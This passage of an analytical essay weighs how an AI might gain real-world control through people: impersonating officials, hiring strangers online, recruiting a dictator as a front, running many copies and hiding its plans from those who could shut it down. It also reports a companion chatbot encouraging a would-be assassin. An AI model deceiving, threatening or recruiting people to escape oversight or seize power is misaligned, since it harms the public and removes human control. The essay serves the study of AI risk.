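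An AI that passes for a person still has no right to command, but Dennett's account of how people might lose their freedom depends less on orders than on persuasion and distraction. He feared that counterfeit people would talk citizens into policies that left them open to further manipulation, or wear them out until they stopped paying attention. Democracy would then lose the informed consent he thought it depended on. On this argument, AI could gain political control without anyone accepting it as a ruler, even if its borrowed authority never lasts.

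Schliesser takes the danger seriously but thinks Dennett overstates it. He argues that large democracies have never had a fully informed public and rely on parties, the press, interest groups and officials to make up for what voters don't know. People already use passwords and identity cards against impostors, and they still do some important things in person, such as marrying or voting in a parliament. A commenter on Schliesser's post gave the example of a counterfeit person who arranges a date and then can't turn up. Another replied that school board meetings had moved to video during the pandemic.

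Schliesser also questions the comparison with money, arguing that counterfeiting mainly harmed rulers, who wanted to control the currency, and that false coins sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. But the comparison is useful for judging impersonation. A forger who spends a false note and leaves town doesn't care that a bank later rejects it. Someone who wanted to issue a country's currency would need people to keep accepting his notes after the bank had examined them.

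Dennett wanted AI systems to mark what they produce, much as many banknotes carry a pattern that protects them from copying, so that telephones and computers could warn their users of counterfeits. Such a warning would probably work better against impersonation than against persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, perhaps because an argument can seem good whoever wrote it. But an order that seems to come from the chief executive loses its force once the employee learns that it didn't. The warning would fail, though, if an AI acting against its developers' wishes used software that left no mark.

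Schliesser warns that governments too afraid of deception could build a surveillance society to keep false people out, which would also damage trust.

### How much human help a catastrophe needs

Some writers, including Yudkowsky and Soares in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, think an AI might need only a couple of human helpers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how one person could release a capable AI without safeguards, which then hacks robots to gain a physical foothold. If either scenario is possible, the AI would need human cooperation only briefly, and its standing among people would hardly matter.

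Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, is more sceptical. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes examining, with two colleagues, whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that this would be very hard, though not impossible. The AI would need to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help, hide its actions for long enough, and keep operating after human society collapsed.

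Vermeer's examples suggest how much the necessary help can vary. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, so whoever released it would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Making the planet too hot for anyone to survive would require producing a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases without international inspectors stopping it. That would take factories, suppliers, transport and many workers who could talk to each other, so a forged order to one plant manager would achieve very little of it.

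The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people.

This is a fair criticism of treating extinction as the only catastrophe, but the example is poor support for the claim that a hidden impostor could rule. The Dutch surrendered to a known state whose army was already in their country and could attack another city. If an AI killed the same number of people through deceived helpers, the survivors might not know whom to surrender to.

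Holden Karnofsky imagines a longer build-up in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He estimates that a company with enough computing power to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money, develop weapons and recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises to treat them well later. These allies would rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters". Because it would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not recognise the danger.

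Impersonation could help to recruit the first allies in this scenario, but other copies of the AI would do most of the jobs that a ruler normally leaves to his staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes a similar point about coups, which normally need many conspirators but might need only a small group with very advanced AI. The critic's claim that people would not obey an AI becomes less reassuring as fewer people have to obey.

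That number may not fall to zero for some time. As Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an AI would have to rely on people for physical work until robots were as common and dexterous as humans, and it would depend on human industry for electricity and hardware. Much of this dependence doesn't require people to obey the AI, because a power station supplies any customer who pays. But an AI that caused a catastrophe too early might destroy the industry that kept it running.

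A few irreversible acts could therefore be enough to cause a terrible event, especially if the people who performed them didn't understand what they were doing. They are much less likely to be enough to cause extinction or give the AI lasting control, unless it already has robots, many copies of itself or other resources that replace human cooperation.

### From one act to a government

The three possible conclusions need different things to be true, and the evidence gets weaker as they become more ambitious.

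| Conclusion | What has to be true | Best evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can cause physical acts through people | Some people act on a false belief about who is giving an order, and AI can create that belief | Telephone hoaxes and the Arup payments, combined with tests of cloned voices | Strong |
| An AI could cause a catastrophe this way | The necessary acts are few, seem harmless to the people who perform them, and are finished before anyone checks | No known case, only scenarios | Uncertain |
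| An AI could rule this way | Many people go on obeying in public after others have questioned the orders | False Dmitry, a human who appeared in person and lasted 11 months | Weak |

Two kinds of evidence together support the first conclusion. Human callers got people to detain and search others, and software can now produce a voice that many listeners accept. The same hoax would probably still work with a machine speaking.

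An AI that could deceive one technician might still be unable to cause a catastrophe, because the technician whose help it needed might recognise the danger or call a supervisor. Nobody has tested this. The history of fraud is a poor guide to how likely such a deception is to succeed, since thieves can fail a hundred times and still make money on the next attempt. An AI planning a catastrophe might also be able to try repeatedly, but a single failure could reveal the plan to people with the power to shut the AI down.

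On the question of ruling, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a comparison with Chile in September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. Humans carried out that coup without AI, but the paper says an AI could conceivably organise a similar one remotely. An AI might well forge an order that moved some troops. But Chile's soldiers knew their commanders, and the officers who took power then governed openly. Forged orders alone would not give an AI anyone to govern openly after a coup.

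Bales describes a more complete loss of control, in which humans no longer have real influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. If it existed, it would probably have better ways to take control than imitating someone's voice.

### Getting cooperation without a false identity

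An AI can get people to act without impersonating anyone, most simply by paying them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) argues that an AI agent with access to a user's money could commit physical crimes by hiring strangers through websites such as Fiverr and Upwork. The people hired might not know they were taking part in a crime.

Krook also describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents advertise tasks for people. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to hand its user, David, a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Anyone who accepted would have known that an AI had placed the advertisement, and would have had no reason to care. But the advertisement doesn't show that anyone did the task. Krook calls the site's operation and funding opaque, and some of its users call it a scam.

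Payment works best for ordinary jobs. A courier will carry a parcel for an unknown customer, but few people would guard a prisoner for someone they don't know. Weber doubted that wages alone could hold a staff together, and his doubts apply here too.

An AI can also influence people without paying them. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told an AI companion he had created on the app Replika that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police arrested him in royal grounds with a crossbow, and a judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Chail had a mental illness and already intended to kill the Queen, and the chatbot did not command him. The case is still evidence that a machine can help move someone towards violence without posing as a person he has to obey.

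A willing human front gives an AI access to a much larger organisation. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI might persuade a dictator to serve its goals in return for technological or political advantages. The dictator already has guards and ministries, and people recognise him. His subordinates would know that the orders came from him, though they might not know why he gave them. If a suspicious general went to see him, he would confirm the order, so a check that exposes an impostor would make this order more convincing.

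The dictator could still change his mind, so an AI in this position would have to remain useful to him or frighten him, as Zhao Gao did with the Qin court. It would have one relationship to maintain instead of thousands, but it could lose all its authority if that relationship failed.

Finally, people can give an AI authority openly. A company might tell its staff to follow an AI's instructions on purchases, or a defence ministry might let one direct supplies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that governments could come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations, and that power could pass to the AI without anyone intending it. An employee who phoned the minister to check would be told to follow the AI's instructions.

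These routes make the identity disanalogy less important than either side assumes. People confer standing, and they can confer it on a machine, so an AI's lack of standing is not part of what it is, as the critic supposes. The stolen standing that the defender of impersonation looks for is a poor basis for lasting control, and an AI might be able to get a real position by being useful. Bales gives a reason it might prefer to do so, which is that force invites retaliation, so an AI could often gain more by trading with people.

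The critic is still right that an AI needs a real person's consent to get a public front or an official post, and that person can refuse. An AI that nobody will front for or appoint can still hire strangers and lie, but both work best for short, limited tasks. The protection the disanalogy offers therefore depends largely on what people with authority decide to hand over.

They can also take the authority back, as Collin did with Jia Tan. This is easy while the organisation can still do the work itself. A ministry that has dismissed the people who used to run its supplies may be able to cancel the AI's authority only by letting the supplies stop.
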